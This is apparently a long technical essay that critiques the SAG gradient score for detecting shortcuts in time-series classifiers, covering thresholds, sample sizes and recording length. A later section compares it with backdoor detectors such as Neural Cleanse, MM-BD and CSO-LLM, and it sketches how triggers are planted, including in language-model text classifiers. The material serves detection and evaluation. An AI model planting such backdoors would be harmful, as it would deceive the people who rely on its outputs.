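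A more general reason is that a gradient measures the model's sensitivity to each input separately, whereas removing a signal can change several inputs at once. Suppose a model's log-odds include the term 5x₁ − 5x₂, so it responds to the difference between the first two measurements. A planted signal that raises both by the same amount leaves the log-odds unchanged, so the model does not rely on it. Yet the gradient has a size of 5 at both measurements, and if it is small elsewhere, the SAG score is close to 0.5. The same can happen with a tag, whose sharp edges may affect many pixels in ways that cancel out.

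The gradient can also be zero at an input the model relies on. In the early-rising network, the gradient at the first step is zero for every defective recording. But if the other measurements were zero, removing the spike would move the log-odds from 3 to −3 and reverse the decision.

The similarity measure may also be part of the problem. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried the measures of Adebayo and colleagues on artificial heatmaps of simple shapes. Maps of pure noise scored about 0.97 for known-signal detection, compared with 1 for a perfect map. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images in their own setup, so the values evidently depend on how the comparison is done.

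### Information that people don't see

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They then trained a classifier on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30 of each. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

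| Planted signal | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (rendered scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The classifier did better than chance even on images that had no signal and belonged to a class not linked to the signal. Its accuracy on these images was 0.59 to 0.69 for dSprites and at least 0.98 for 3dshapes. A person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps, so this result favours automatic scores over visual inspection.

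This result is weaker support for the SAG score in particular. The classifier learned from 140 labelled models, and those labelled "spurious" had all learned the same signal that the classifier later had to detect. An auditor has one model, no label and no idea what the shortcut looks like. The SAG score uses a fixed rule about the largest share of the gradient instead of a trained classifier. Cardozo and colleagues show that heatmaps contain enough information to detect a shortcut, but they don't show that this rule extracts that information.

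### Evidence from text

How an auditor condenses the gradients can matter more than the gradients themselves. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented words into film reviews and online comments so that the words determined the label. The label depended on a single word in some datasets, and on two words together or their order in others. They then ranked the words of each text by importance and measured precision, the share of top-ranked words that were shortcuts. They tested BERT, a language model that processes all the words of a text together, and the LSTM, an older type of network that reads them in sequence.

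| | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient, one-word shortcut | 0.99 | 0.95–1.00 on reviews, 0.29–0.37 on comments |
| Size of the gradient, two-word shortcut | 0.87–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Average of the signed gradient, all shortcuts | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |

These models take in each word as a long list of numbers, each with its own gradient. In BERT, measuring the overall size of a word's gradients found the shortcut almost perfectly. Averaging the signed gradients missed it more than half the time, because positive and negative values cancelled. Whether a method averages before or after dropping the signs can therefore determine whether it works. The SAG score also averages first, but over examples, so these results don't show that it would fail. An auditor whose recordings have several sensor channels would face nearly the same choice as Bastings and colleagues when combining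 the channels.

A precision of about 0.5 for a two-word shortcut is less of a concern for the SAG score, because a single high peak is enough to flag the class. That precision can mean that one of the two words ranks at the top and the other far down the list.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a subtler shortcut by linking actors' names to positive or negative film reviews in 0.3% of the training data for GPT-2, a language model. Inserting the name linked to negative reviews into positive reviews cut accuracy on the positive reviews from 84% to 54%. Integrated Gradients separated the shortcut names from random names less well than two methods that don't use gradients. One hides words and measures how the prediction changes, and the other traces the decision through the model's internal components. Eshuijs and colleagues didn't test plain gradients, but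 their result suggests that rare shortcuts are harder for gradient methods to detect than the invented words were.

### Evidence from time series

Adebayo and colleagues said it was unclear whether their findings would hold for time series. Since then, researchers have built tests in which the location of the evidence is known. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) generates artificial recordings, compares importance maps with the true location, and also checks the maps by altering the steps they mark as important. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a software package for testing on this kind of artificial data. *GRAIL* (2026) uses heart recordings in which cardiologists marked the parts of each beat, and its baselines include gradients multiplied by the input values. These tests measure how well a method finds the evidence within a recording,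 whereas the SAG score needs only a peak in the class average.

*TimeSliver* (2026) retrains a model on the highest-ranked time steps, much as DiffROAR does with pixels. It adds steps in rank order, starting with the highest, because the useful information in a time series is often spread over many steps. The SAG score is least sensitive to shortcuts that are spread out in this way. *AnchorMoE* (2026) inserts patterns 16 steps long into recordings of 128 steps. One of its datasets also has a weak class-dependent shift along a whole channel, but the answer key omits it. A model could use the shift to predict the class, and a map that correctly showed this would score lower. So a good result on such a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a method finds shortcuts.

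*Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) studies a similar problem, how to find which of many measurements from a device reveal secret data. Gradients and several related methods tended to give some informative measurements low importance, especially when many measurements were informative. This is a serious fault for anyone who wants a complete list of the leaks. It could help the SAG score, since a long shortcut is easier to flag when only a few of its steps have large gradients. But an auditor might then remove only those steps and leave the rest of the shortcut in the data.

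## How well did the score find planted shortcuts, and how much rests on 0.15?

Ibarra and colleagues ran the only published test of the SAG score when they proposed it. They planted a point shortcut in small time-series datasets, trained a network on each altered dataset and another on its original, and checked which scores exceeded 0.15. The altered datasets mostly scored higher than the originals, so the score does detect this kind of shortcut, but the evidence for setting the threshold at 0.15 is much weaker.

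### The experiment

The data came from the UCR archive, a free collection of time series datasets that researchers have used since 2002 to compare classification methods. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes an edition with 128 datasets. Ibarra and colleagues used datasets with two classes. In each one, they added a spike to the first time step of every positive training example and left the negative examples unchanged. They then trained ResNet18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

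The spike lowered test accuracy on GunPoint from 90% to 49%. According to the documentation of pyts, a Python library for time series, each GunPoint recording follows an actor's right hand while the actor either draws and aims a replica gun or just points a finger. The dataset has 50 training and 150 test recordings, each with 150 time steps. The test recordings don't contain the spike, so a network that relies only on it will classify them all as negative and be right about half the time. The drop to 49% therefore suggests that the network had learned almost nothing besides the spike.

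Even the 90% is low for this dataset. Dau and colleagues list GunPoint among twelve datasets on which at least one method reaches 100%. A better-trained network might have a higher or lower clean score, but nobody has checked.

Ibarra and colleagues started with 40 datasets and kept the 24 in which the spike clearly worsened the test loss. The original and altered versions of each dataset differ only in the spike, so a higher score on the altered version has to come from the spike or from chance variation in training.

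### Hits, misses and wrong classes

At a threshold of 0.15, the score flagged 19 of the 24 altered datasets and none of the originals. Either class can trigger the flag, so a dataset's score is the higher of its two class scores.

DodgerLoopWeekend scored lowest of the five misses, below 0.07 even with the spike. One of the other four scored between 0.07 and 0.10, two between 0.11 and 0.14, and one between 0.14 and 0.15. A slightly lower threshold would have caught the last one.

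DodgerLoopWeekend contains traffic counts from a road sensor near the Dodgers' baseball stadium in Los Angeles, and the task is to tell weekdays from weekends. The source data, in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Dodgers Loop Sensor*, have 288 counts per day, some of them missing. The UCR Archive (2018) stores the gaps in a related dataset as "not a number", which must be replaced before a network can train on the data. Gaps filled with zeros would look like sudden drops in traffic, and the network might respond to those too. Weekday and weekend traffic also differ for hours at a time, which would spread the gradient over many steps. Either could explain the low score, but both are guesses.

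The score was better at detecting altered datasets than at identifying which class had been altered. In Ham, ItalyPowerDemand, PowerCons and SharePriceIncrease, both the spiked class and the untouched class scored above 0.15. The score flagged only the spiked class in 15 of the 24 altered datasets. Double flags are unsurprising in two-class datasets, since a linear model always gives both classes the same score.

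These four datasets also show that the false positive rate for a class depends on what is in the other class. None of the 48 classes in the original datasets scored above 0.15, but four of the 24 untouched classes (17%) in the altered datasets did.

An auditor could check the highest-scoring flagged class first. In the published results, that class was the spiked one in 18 of the 19 flagged datasets. The exception was SharePriceIncrease, where the untouched class scored higher.

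SharePriceIncrease is one of 30 datasets that *Bake off redux* (2023), a large comparison of time-series classifiers, added to the older archive. Each example covers 60 days. *D3A-TS* (2023), a paper on generating extra training data, describes the values as daily percentage changes in a company's share price before it reports its earnings. The positive class contains the 605 cases in which the price then rose by more than 5%, and the other class contains 1,326 cases.

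That imbalance may explain the reversal. If the network treats the first step much as a linear model would, both classes have a peak of the same relative size there. The random gradients at the other steps cancel more completely in the larger class, so the peak stands out more in that class, which in SharePriceIncrease is the class without the spike.

### Moving the threshold

The table below applies other thresholds to the published scores. Its counts, and the intervals and length calculations that follow, are not in the paper.

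| Threshold ε | Altered datasets flagged (of 24) | Originals flagged (of 24) | Total errors (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 23 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 22 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.11 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.14 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| **0.15** | **19** | **0** | **5** |
| 0.20 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

The detection rate falls quickly above 0.15. Raising the threshold to 0.20 misses five more datasets with planted shortcuts and prevents no false alarms, because no original dataset scores above 0.15. Lowering it to 0.11 finds three more shortcuts but raises one false alarm. This gives the fewest errors of any threshold in the table, but whether it is the better choice depends on how serious a false alarm is.

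No gap separates the scores of the original and altered datasets where a threshold would naturally fall. Five altered datasets score below 0.15, and the highest original scores 0.1457. If there were a wide gap, the exact value of ε would hardly matter, and a new dataset from either group would probably fall on the correct side of it.

The AUC, which summarises all possible thresholds, is about 0.96 for altered datasets against originals. This means the original scores higher in about 23 of the 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of one altered dataset and one original. The four misses other than DodgerLoopWeekend can account for at most seven of those 23 pairs. The rest must involve DodgerLoopWeekend, so its altered version scored below more than half of the originals, and no reasonable threshold would have found its spike.

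The AUC of 0.96 doesn't depend on the 0.15 threshold, and it suggests that the score ranks datasets usefully for this type of shortcut. But an auditor with a single dataset has nothing to rank, so they need a threshold.

### Where does 0.15 come from?

The paper doesn't derive ε or test it on separate data. The published threshold is 0.0043 above the highest original score. If that score had been 3% higher, the result would have been one false positive in 24.

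This may be a coincidence, since 0.15 is a round number. But a researcher who raised the threshold in steps of 0.05 until none of the 48 scores was a false positive would also have stopped at 0.15, because there are two false positives at 0.10 and none at 0.15. If Ibarra and colleagues chose the threshold in a similar way, the lack of false positives results from that choice and is weak evidence of how the threshold would do on new data.

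Dau and colleagues warn about this problem in work on the UCR archive. Researchers can tune a setting on the test data openly, or less visibly by choosing a default value after seeing the results. Their checklist for new methods includes optimising all parameters on the training set alone. The equivalent here would be to choose ε using some datasets and report the two rates on the others.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the bias that comes from choosing a cutoff and judging it on the same people. The questionnaire gives each person a depression score. The researchers drew many samples from a large pool of data, picked the best cutoff for each sample, and compared its apparent accuracy with the accuracy of the best cutoff in the full pool.

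| People in the sample | Overestimate of the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |

*Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* likewise notes that choosing a cutoff from the data can make a test look better than it is, particularly in small samples. The SAG experiment has only 48 scores.

Neither the size nor the direction of the bias in the depression study carries over here. In that study, nearly all the bias was an overestimate of the detection rate, and the share of healthy people correctly identified as healthy was off by less than one percentage point. A rule that demands zero false positives would instead make the false positive rate look too low, while the detection rate might even be lower than a different threshold would allow.

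### What 24 datasets can establish

Even if 0.15 had been fixed in advance, 24 datasets would give only a rough estimate of each rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate.

For zero flags in 24 originals, the textbook formula, based on the normal distribution, gives an interval from 0% to 0%. This wrongly implies that 24 datasets are enough to rule out false positives. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper about testing language models, compares several kinds of interval in simulations. In small samples, only the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one contained the true rate about as often as they should. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results. The Clopper–Pearson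 interval is more cautious and usually a little wider.

| Result | Normal formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals flagged: 0 of 24 | 0–0% | 0–14% | 0–14% |
| Altered datasets flagged: 19 of 24 | 63–95% | 60–91% | 58–93% |
| Exactly the right class flagged: 15 of 24 | 43–82% | 43–79% | 41–81% |

So the results are compatible with a threshold that flags one clean dataset in seven, or one that misses four shortcuts in ten. An experiment with 24 clean datasets would produce no false positives 29% of the time if the true false positive rate were 5%, and 8% of the time if it were 10%. To bring the upper limit on that rate down to 5%, researchers would need to test about 72 clean datasets with none flagged.

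These intervals also assume that the 24 datasets are independent draws from the kind of data the auditor will meet. Dau and colleagues admit that the archive leans towards its maintainers' personal interests and towards data that were easy to collect. Its two Freezer datasets also share a test set, and three newer GunPoint datasets reuse the recordings of the original one. Related datasets in a sample provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, so the real uncertainty for a hospital or factory is probably larger than the table shows.

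### The sixteen datasets left out

Ibarra and colleagues kept only datasets in which the spike did visible harm. This makes sense if the aim is to detect shortcuts that a model relies on, because the score can't detect a spike that the network ignores. But it means that 79% is not the rate at which the score finds shortcuts present in the data. Across all 40 datasets with a spike, that rate would be between 48% (19 of 40), if the score flagged none of the 16 excluded datasets, and 88% (35 of 40), if it flagged all of them.

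The selection also needed test data without the spike. An auditor approving a model doesn't have that data, so they can't first check whether a shortcut is harmful and then apply the score only where it is.

There was no good reason to drop the 16 originals when calculating the false positive rate, because whether a spike would harm the model has little to do with whether the unaltered data are clean. If those originals had also scored below 0.15, there would have been zero false positives out of 40, and the upper limit on the rate would have fallen from 14% to 9%. If a few had scored above 0.15, the main claim for the threshold would have failed.

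Dau and colleagues show how much the choice of datasets can matter with a deliberately silly method, which deletes the first quarter of every recording before comparing them. It beats the standard method on all 20 datasets they present, but on all 85 datasets then in the archive, it wins on 19 and loses or draws on 66. They don't object to using a subset if the researchers explain why, and Ibarra and colleagues do give their reason. But researchers know the acceptable reasons that Dau and colleagues list, such as a method being too slow for large datasets, before they see any results, while they learn of the harm done by the spike only after training.

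### Longer recordings get lower scores

The datasets also differ in recording length, which strongly affects the score. The minimum score, 1/m for m time steps, falls as recordings get longer, but a more useful baseline is the score of a class whose averaged gradient is pure noise, with an independent, normally distributed value at each step. The table gives the approximate average of this noise score, and the last column shows how far the largest δ must exceed the average of the other δ values for the class to reach 0.15.

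| Time steps | Average score for noise | Peak needed to reach 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.12 | 4 times the average of the other steps |
| 60 | 0.05 | 10 times |
| 150 | 0.024 | 26 times |
| 300 | 0.013 | 53 times |
| 512 | 0.008 | 90 times |
| 900 | 0.005 | 159 times |

With 24 steps, the noise score is close to the threshold, and a class with no pattern would exceed 0.15 nearly one time in ten. With 900 steps, the threshold is about 30 times the noise score. These figures are rough because real gradients at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, which lowers the noise score somewhat.

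The highest original score, 0.1457, belongs to ItalyPowerDemand, which records electricity demand over 24 hours. This is only about 1.2 times what noise would give, so the score is unremarkable for such a short series. Every other dataset's original scores are below 0.11, so ItalyPowerDemand is the only dataset that would give a false positive at a threshold of 0.11 or 0.14. It is also among the datasets in which both classes were flagged after the spike was added, and its length alone may explain why the untouched class was flagged.

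The second-highest original score is more unusual. It is between 0.10 and 0.11, roughly eight times the noise score, and comes from a Freezer dataset with about 300 time steps. The task is to tell apart the power use of two freezers in the same house. Dau and colleagues point out that the recordings look alike overall but differ slightly just after the fiftieth time step, when the compressor has started up. A network that uses this difference could legitimately concentrate its gradient there.

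Multiplying the score by the number of time steps overcorrects for series length on the real datasets. The product is the ratio of the largest δ to the average δ, and for noise it rises only from about 2.8 at 24 steps to 4.3 at 900. But the original BeetleFly dataset, made from insect outlines with 512 points each, reaches 33.9, while GunPoint with its spike reaches only 32.6. Any threshold that catches the spike in GunPoint would therefore also flag clean BeetleFly data. ItalyPowerDemand could never go above 24, even if the whole gradient fell on the spike.

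The correction goes wrong because gradients in trained networks aren't noise. In a long recording, the real evidence may still occupy only a few dozen steps, so the largest value is further above the average than it would be in a short one. Dividing each score by the noise score for its length works slightly better, giving about 9 for altered GunPoint and 8 for original BeetleFly. The altered dataset correctly scores higher, but the difference is too small to set a threshold between them confidently.

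### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Every shortcut in the experiment was a spike that the researchers had added, so the results don't show how often the score finds shortcuts that arise by accident. Recordings of patients' speech probably contain such shortcuts. In *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), Jouaiti and Ma tested whether a classifier could recognise illnesses from the parts of a recording without speech. They removed the speech, joined the remaining pieces, and trained the same type of classifier on these and on the full recordings. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) with features from the speech model wav2vec 2.0.

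| Dataset | Task | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscles | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WoZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |

On TORGO and DAIC-WoZ, silence was at least as useful as speech. Jouaiti and Ma suggest that the classifier picks up background noise, the microphone or other recording conditions. The evidence is mixed, since with these features silence did clearly worse than speech on the two Parkinson's datasets. TORGO has only 15 speakers, about three of whom were in the test set. The UCLASS result concerns where a recording was made, so it shows that a classifier can recognise a place from silence but doesn't show that any diagnosis was wrong.

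If background noise is the cue, it runs through the whole recording. The audio had 16,000 samples per second, so a gradient spread evenly over one second would give a SAG score of about 0.00006. The 0.15 threshold, which was tested only on single spikes, would miss such a shortcut. The metal press data of Kraus and colleagues would be a good first test of the score on a natural shortcut, because they include versions with and without the misleading link between speed and defects.

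### One position, one network, one run

The spike was always at the first time step. A convolutional network's filters slide along the recording, and fewer of their positions cover the first step than a step in the middle. The same spike fixed at another step could therefore produce a different score.

A shortcut whose position varies between examples is likely to be even harder to find. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues added coughs at random points to recordings of emotional speech, but only to those labelled "happy". The model's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. It had clearly learned to use the coughs, but an average over the class would spread their effect across the whole recording. They instead looked for the coughs in individual recordings, by blanking out short stretches and measuring how the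 model's output changed.

The shortcut was also perfectly reliable in training. Every positive example had the spike and no negative example did, so the network could fit the training data from one number. If only 80% of the positive examples had the spike, the network would need other features to classify the rest, and some of the gradient would probably move to those features. The experiment didn't measure how quickly the score would fall as the shortcut became less reliable.

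Results from Kraus and colleagues give some idea of how much the choice of network matters. They tested a convolutional network and OFA, a model built on a pretrained language model, on the same planted shortcuts. With a shortcut at one place in time, average test accuracy per class on FordA was 0.71 for the convolutional network and 0.50 for OFA. On Sleep, it was 0.10 for the convolutional network and 0.21 for OFA. They didn't compute SAG scores, but if the same shortcut affects two networks' accuracy so differently, there is little reason to expect that when one network's score crosses 0.15, the other's will too.

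Retraining can also change the result. Kraus and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and the convolutional network's test accuracy on the press data averaged 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Small datasets can be sensitive even to rounding. Dau and colleagues describe two sets of results from the same method that differed by up to 6% on some datasets because one group had rounded the data to six decimal places and the other to eight. Ibarra and colleagues report no repeated runs. The original ItalyPowerDemand score is within 3% of the threshold and one of the misses is within 7%, so a second run could easily change both counts.

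Many of the archive's datasets are smaller than other researchers consider suitable for such tests. Kraus and colleagues excluded datasets with fewer than 1,000 training examples or fewer than 100 time steps. By those criteria, GunPoint has too few training examples and ItalyPowerDemand has too few time steps.

Datasets with many classes are also more likely to be falsely flagged, because each class adds another chance of error. One dataset in the archive has vital-sign recordings from 52 pigs, with each pig as its own class and two training examples per class. If every clean class had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a clean dataset with 52 classes would be flagged 41% of the time. The SAG score also relies on averaging to remove random variation, and averaging over two examples removes very little of it.

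## Can the other classes in the same dataset supply the threshold?

The threshold of 0.15 is the same for recordings of 24 steps and of 900, although their clean scores differ widely. This is mostly not a problem within one dataset, because the classes usually share a recording length, a network and a training run. An auditor could therefore check whether the highest-scoring class stands out from the others, instead of comparing its score with a number chosen in advance.

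Researchers who look for backdoors already compare each class with the others. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model so that the model assigns any input containing a certain pattern (the trigger) to a class the attacker chose (the target class). Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, point out that many detectors compute a score for every class and report a backdoor if one class's score is an outlier.

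### How a trigger resembles a shortcut

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training examples from other classes and relabelling them as the target class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) describes triggers as creating "shortcuts" into the target class. Like a point shortcut, a trigger is a fixed pattern that goes with one label in the training data. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes a trigger detectable. The real features of a class vary from example to example, as the birds in a "bird" class do, but the trigger stays the same, so the network overfits to it. The same argument should hold for a spike at the first time step.

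But a shortcut can leave a much weaker mark on the model than a trigger, because a trigger has to outweigh the real evidence for another class. Suppose a linear model gets every training example right, and the raw score of the correct class always leads by at least τ. For a picture of a dog, the "dog" score then exceeds the "cat" score by at least τ. If the same picture with a trigger is labelled "cat", the "cat" score must exceed the "dog" score by at least τ, so the trigger alone has to shift the difference by at least 2τ. A shortcut appears in examples that already belong to the class, so it may supply the whole lead or almost none of it.

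One experiment with MM-BD is closer to the shortcut case, because the trigger appeared only in images that truly belonged to the target class. MM-BD found the backdoor in all ten models when the trigger sent 94% of test images to that class, but in only one of ten when it sent 11%. Even this experiment favors the detector, because the researchers had damaged the real features of those images to make the network learn the trigger.

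### Distance from the median

Neural Cleanse scores each class by the size of the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. A target class needs an unusually small patch, because the trigger already does the job. The detector then computes an anomaly index for each class:

anomaly index = |score − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the scores follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median patch. For SAG scores, an auditor would look for unusually high values instead.

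Suppose nine of a dataset's ten classes have SAG scores of 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, and the tenth has a score of 0.14.

1. The median of the ten scores is 0.05.
2. The median distance from 0.05 is 0.01, and multiplying by 1.4826 gives 0.0148.
3. The tenth class is 0.09 above the median, so its index is 0.09 / 0.0148, or 6.1.

The index flags this class, which a fixed threshold of 0.15 would miss. If longer recordings halved all ten scores, the index would still be 6.1.

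In the original tests, six image classifiers with backdoors each had a class with an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. The classifiers identified digits, traffic signs and faces, and had between 10 and 2,622 classes.

### A p-value from the other classes

MM-BD searches for the input that gives a class the largest possible lead over the runner-up, and uses the size of that lead as the class's score. The search starts from random inputs, so it needs no data. The rule for judging the highest score doesn't depend on where the scores come from:

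1. Set aside the highest score, r_max.
2. Fit a probability distribution to the scores of the other K − 1 classes. H(r) is then the estimated chance that a clean class scores r or less. Wang, Xiang and colleagues use a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers.
3. Compute p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1).
4. If p is below 0.05, report a backdoor in the class with the highest score.

H raised to the power K − 1 is the chance that K − 1 independent clean scores are all at or below r_max. The p-value is the chance that at least one of them is above r_max.

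This corrects for the number of classes. Suppose a clean class has a 1% chance of scoring above r_max. With 10 classes, p is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.09. With 100 classes, it is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.63, so a score that high would not be unusual. To get p below 0.05, the chance for each clean class has to be under about 0.57% with 10 classes and 0.05% with 100.

The two rules can disagree. The table keeps the nine lower scores from the example and varies the tenth.

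| Score of the tenth class | Anomaly index | p-value | Which rule flags it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2.02 | 0.11 | Anomaly index only |
| 0.09 | 2.7 | 0.02 | Both |
| 0.14 | 6.1 | below 0.001 | Both |

Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested MM-BD with ten kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It detected the backdoor and named the right target class for 77% to 100% of the models, depending on the kind of backdoor, and for 91% on average. The test closest to time series used recordings of spoken commands, with a trigger covering 40 of the 8,000 values in each recording. MM-BD was right about all ten models with a backdoor and all ten clean ones. On three-dimensional point clouds, it found seven of ten backdoors and wrongly flagged two of ten clean models.

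### How often do the rules flag clean models?

Both detectors are designed to wrongly flag about 5% of clean models, which is the false positive rate used here. Neural Cleanse had far higher rates in later tests. The table gives results from Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) and from Yang and colleagues (2025).

| Images | Neural Cleanse, 2022 | Neural Cleanse, 2025 | MM-BD, 2022 | MM-BD, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
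| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 43% | 28% | 13% | 14% |
| GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | 33% | 38% | 10% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 47% | not tested | 0% | not tested |
| TinyImageNet (40 classes in 2025) | 70% | 90% | 0% | 22% |

In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) found a rate of 40% for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, but only 10% on GTSRB and on a third image set. All three tests come from overlapping groups of researchers who were presenting their own detectors, and each test used only 10 to 30 clean models per image set. Still, rates of 40% or more would be unlikely to arise by chance if the true rate were 5%.

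One likely cause is that the cut at 2 stays the same however many classes there are. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary scores lie more than two standard deviations out on any one side. Xiang and colleagues note that with enough scores, some clean one is almost certain to pass any constant cut. They replace it with

cut = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N)),

where N is the number of clean scores, β is the desired false positive rate, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The table shows what this gives for β = 5%, assuming independent scores from a normal distribution.

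| Number of scores | Chance that a clean score passes a cut of 2 | Cut for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 100 | 90% | 3.28 |
| 1,283 | nearly 100% | 3.94 |

The last row matches a face-recognition model on which Wang, Yao and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse. One of its 1,283 classes had a backdoor, and the detector also flagged 23 clean classes. If patch sizes were normally distributed, about 29 would be expected past the cut. However, the detector flagged no classes in the clean version of the same model, so patch sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution closely.

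The p-value has a different weakness. Setting aside the highest score makes sense if that class has a backdoor. In a clean model, though, the highest score belongs to the ordinary spread, and leaving it out makes the fitted curve too narrow. Suppose clean scores follow an exponential distribution, the simplest kind of gamma distribution, and the auditor fits an exponential curve to all but the highest. The cut at 0.05 would then flag this share of clean datasets:

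| Classes | Clean datasets flagged |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 7% |

Real scores will have some other distribution, but MM-BD's own results show a similar pattern, with four of 30 clean models flagged on CIFAR-10 and none of 30 on CIFAR-100. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the false positives to the small number of scores, since ten classes leave only nine for fitting the curve. When they tightened the threshold on CIFAR-10 from 0.05 to 0.005, the false positive rate fell from 11.3% to zero and the detection rate fell from 91% to 82%. (They don't explain why the 11.3% differs from the 13.3% in their main results.) An auditor can't simply adopt 0.005, because the right threshold depends on the number of classes and how their scores are distributed.

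Unequal class sizes can also produce an outlier. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues gave one class far more training images than the others, MM-BD flagged the model even though it was clean. SAG scores may have the same problem, since they also depend on class size. A clean class can also stand out because its real features are unusually distinctive.

### Two classes are too few

With two classes, the anomaly index is useless because it can never reach 2. If the scores are 0.02 and 0.60, the median is 0.31, and both scores are 0.29 away from it. The MAD is therefore also 0.29, and both classes have an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Any other pair of unequal scores gives the same index.

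The p-value fails too. Setting aside the higher score leaves only one, and the auditor can't use a single score to estimate how much clean scores vary. A gamma distribution has two parameters, too many to fit to one score. An exponential distribution has only one, so the auditor could fit it, but the rule would then flag any dataset in which one score is at least about three times the other. If clean scores were exponential, the rule would flag half of all clean datasets.

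A third class makes the index usable in principle, but hardly reliable. The highest class passes the cut if its score is more than about three times as far from the middle score as the middle score is from the lowest. If the scores of three clean classes fell at random within some range, this would happen a quarter of the time.

Every dataset in Ibarra and colleagues' experiment has two classes, so their published scores can't show how well either rule would work for SAG. Because of these limits, neither rule can be used in many ordinary audits, including audits of any model that only separates "defective" from "normal" or "ill" from "healthy".

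The same gap arises in *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which looks for backdoors in language models that classify texts. For each class, the detector searches for a phrase that moves texts from other classes into it. The score is that class's probability minus the correct class's, averaged over the texts with the phrase added. With five or more classes, the detector uses the p-value from MM-BD. With fewer, it uses a fixed threshold and reports a backdoor if the highest score is above 0.9.

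The fallback worked well on film reviews with two classes, positive and negative. For a small language model, the version of the detector that searches actual words found nine or ten of every ten backdoors, depending on the kind, and flagged none of ten clean models. In a test with seven classes and a larger model, it used the p-value and again found nine or ten of every ten backdoors, but flagged one of ten clean models.

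That success doesn't carry over to a fixed threshold for SAG. In any dataset, a lead of 0.9 means that the phrase makes the model almost certain of the wrong class. SAG scores depend on recording length, so the same score can mean different things in different datasets. The detector also penalises phrases that resemble the normal content of a class, such as "magnificent" for positive reviews. Li and colleagues found that without this penalty, the same search flagged all ten clean models on the film reviews. Their fixed threshold works because the penalty lowers the clean scores, and SAG has no comparable step.

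### When several classes carry shortcuts

Both rules assume that most classes are clean. This is reasonable for backdoors, since an attacker who plants many of them is more likely to be found out. But accidental shortcuts can affect any number of classes. For example, if each class's recordings come from a different clinic, they may contain traces of that clinic's equipment. If those traces are about equally strong, no class stands out.

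The p-value can fail when a dataset has as few as two or three shortcut classes. The next table starts from the ten-class example and replaces the highest clean scores, one at a time, with 0.14.

| Classes scoring 0.14 | Anomaly index of those classes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

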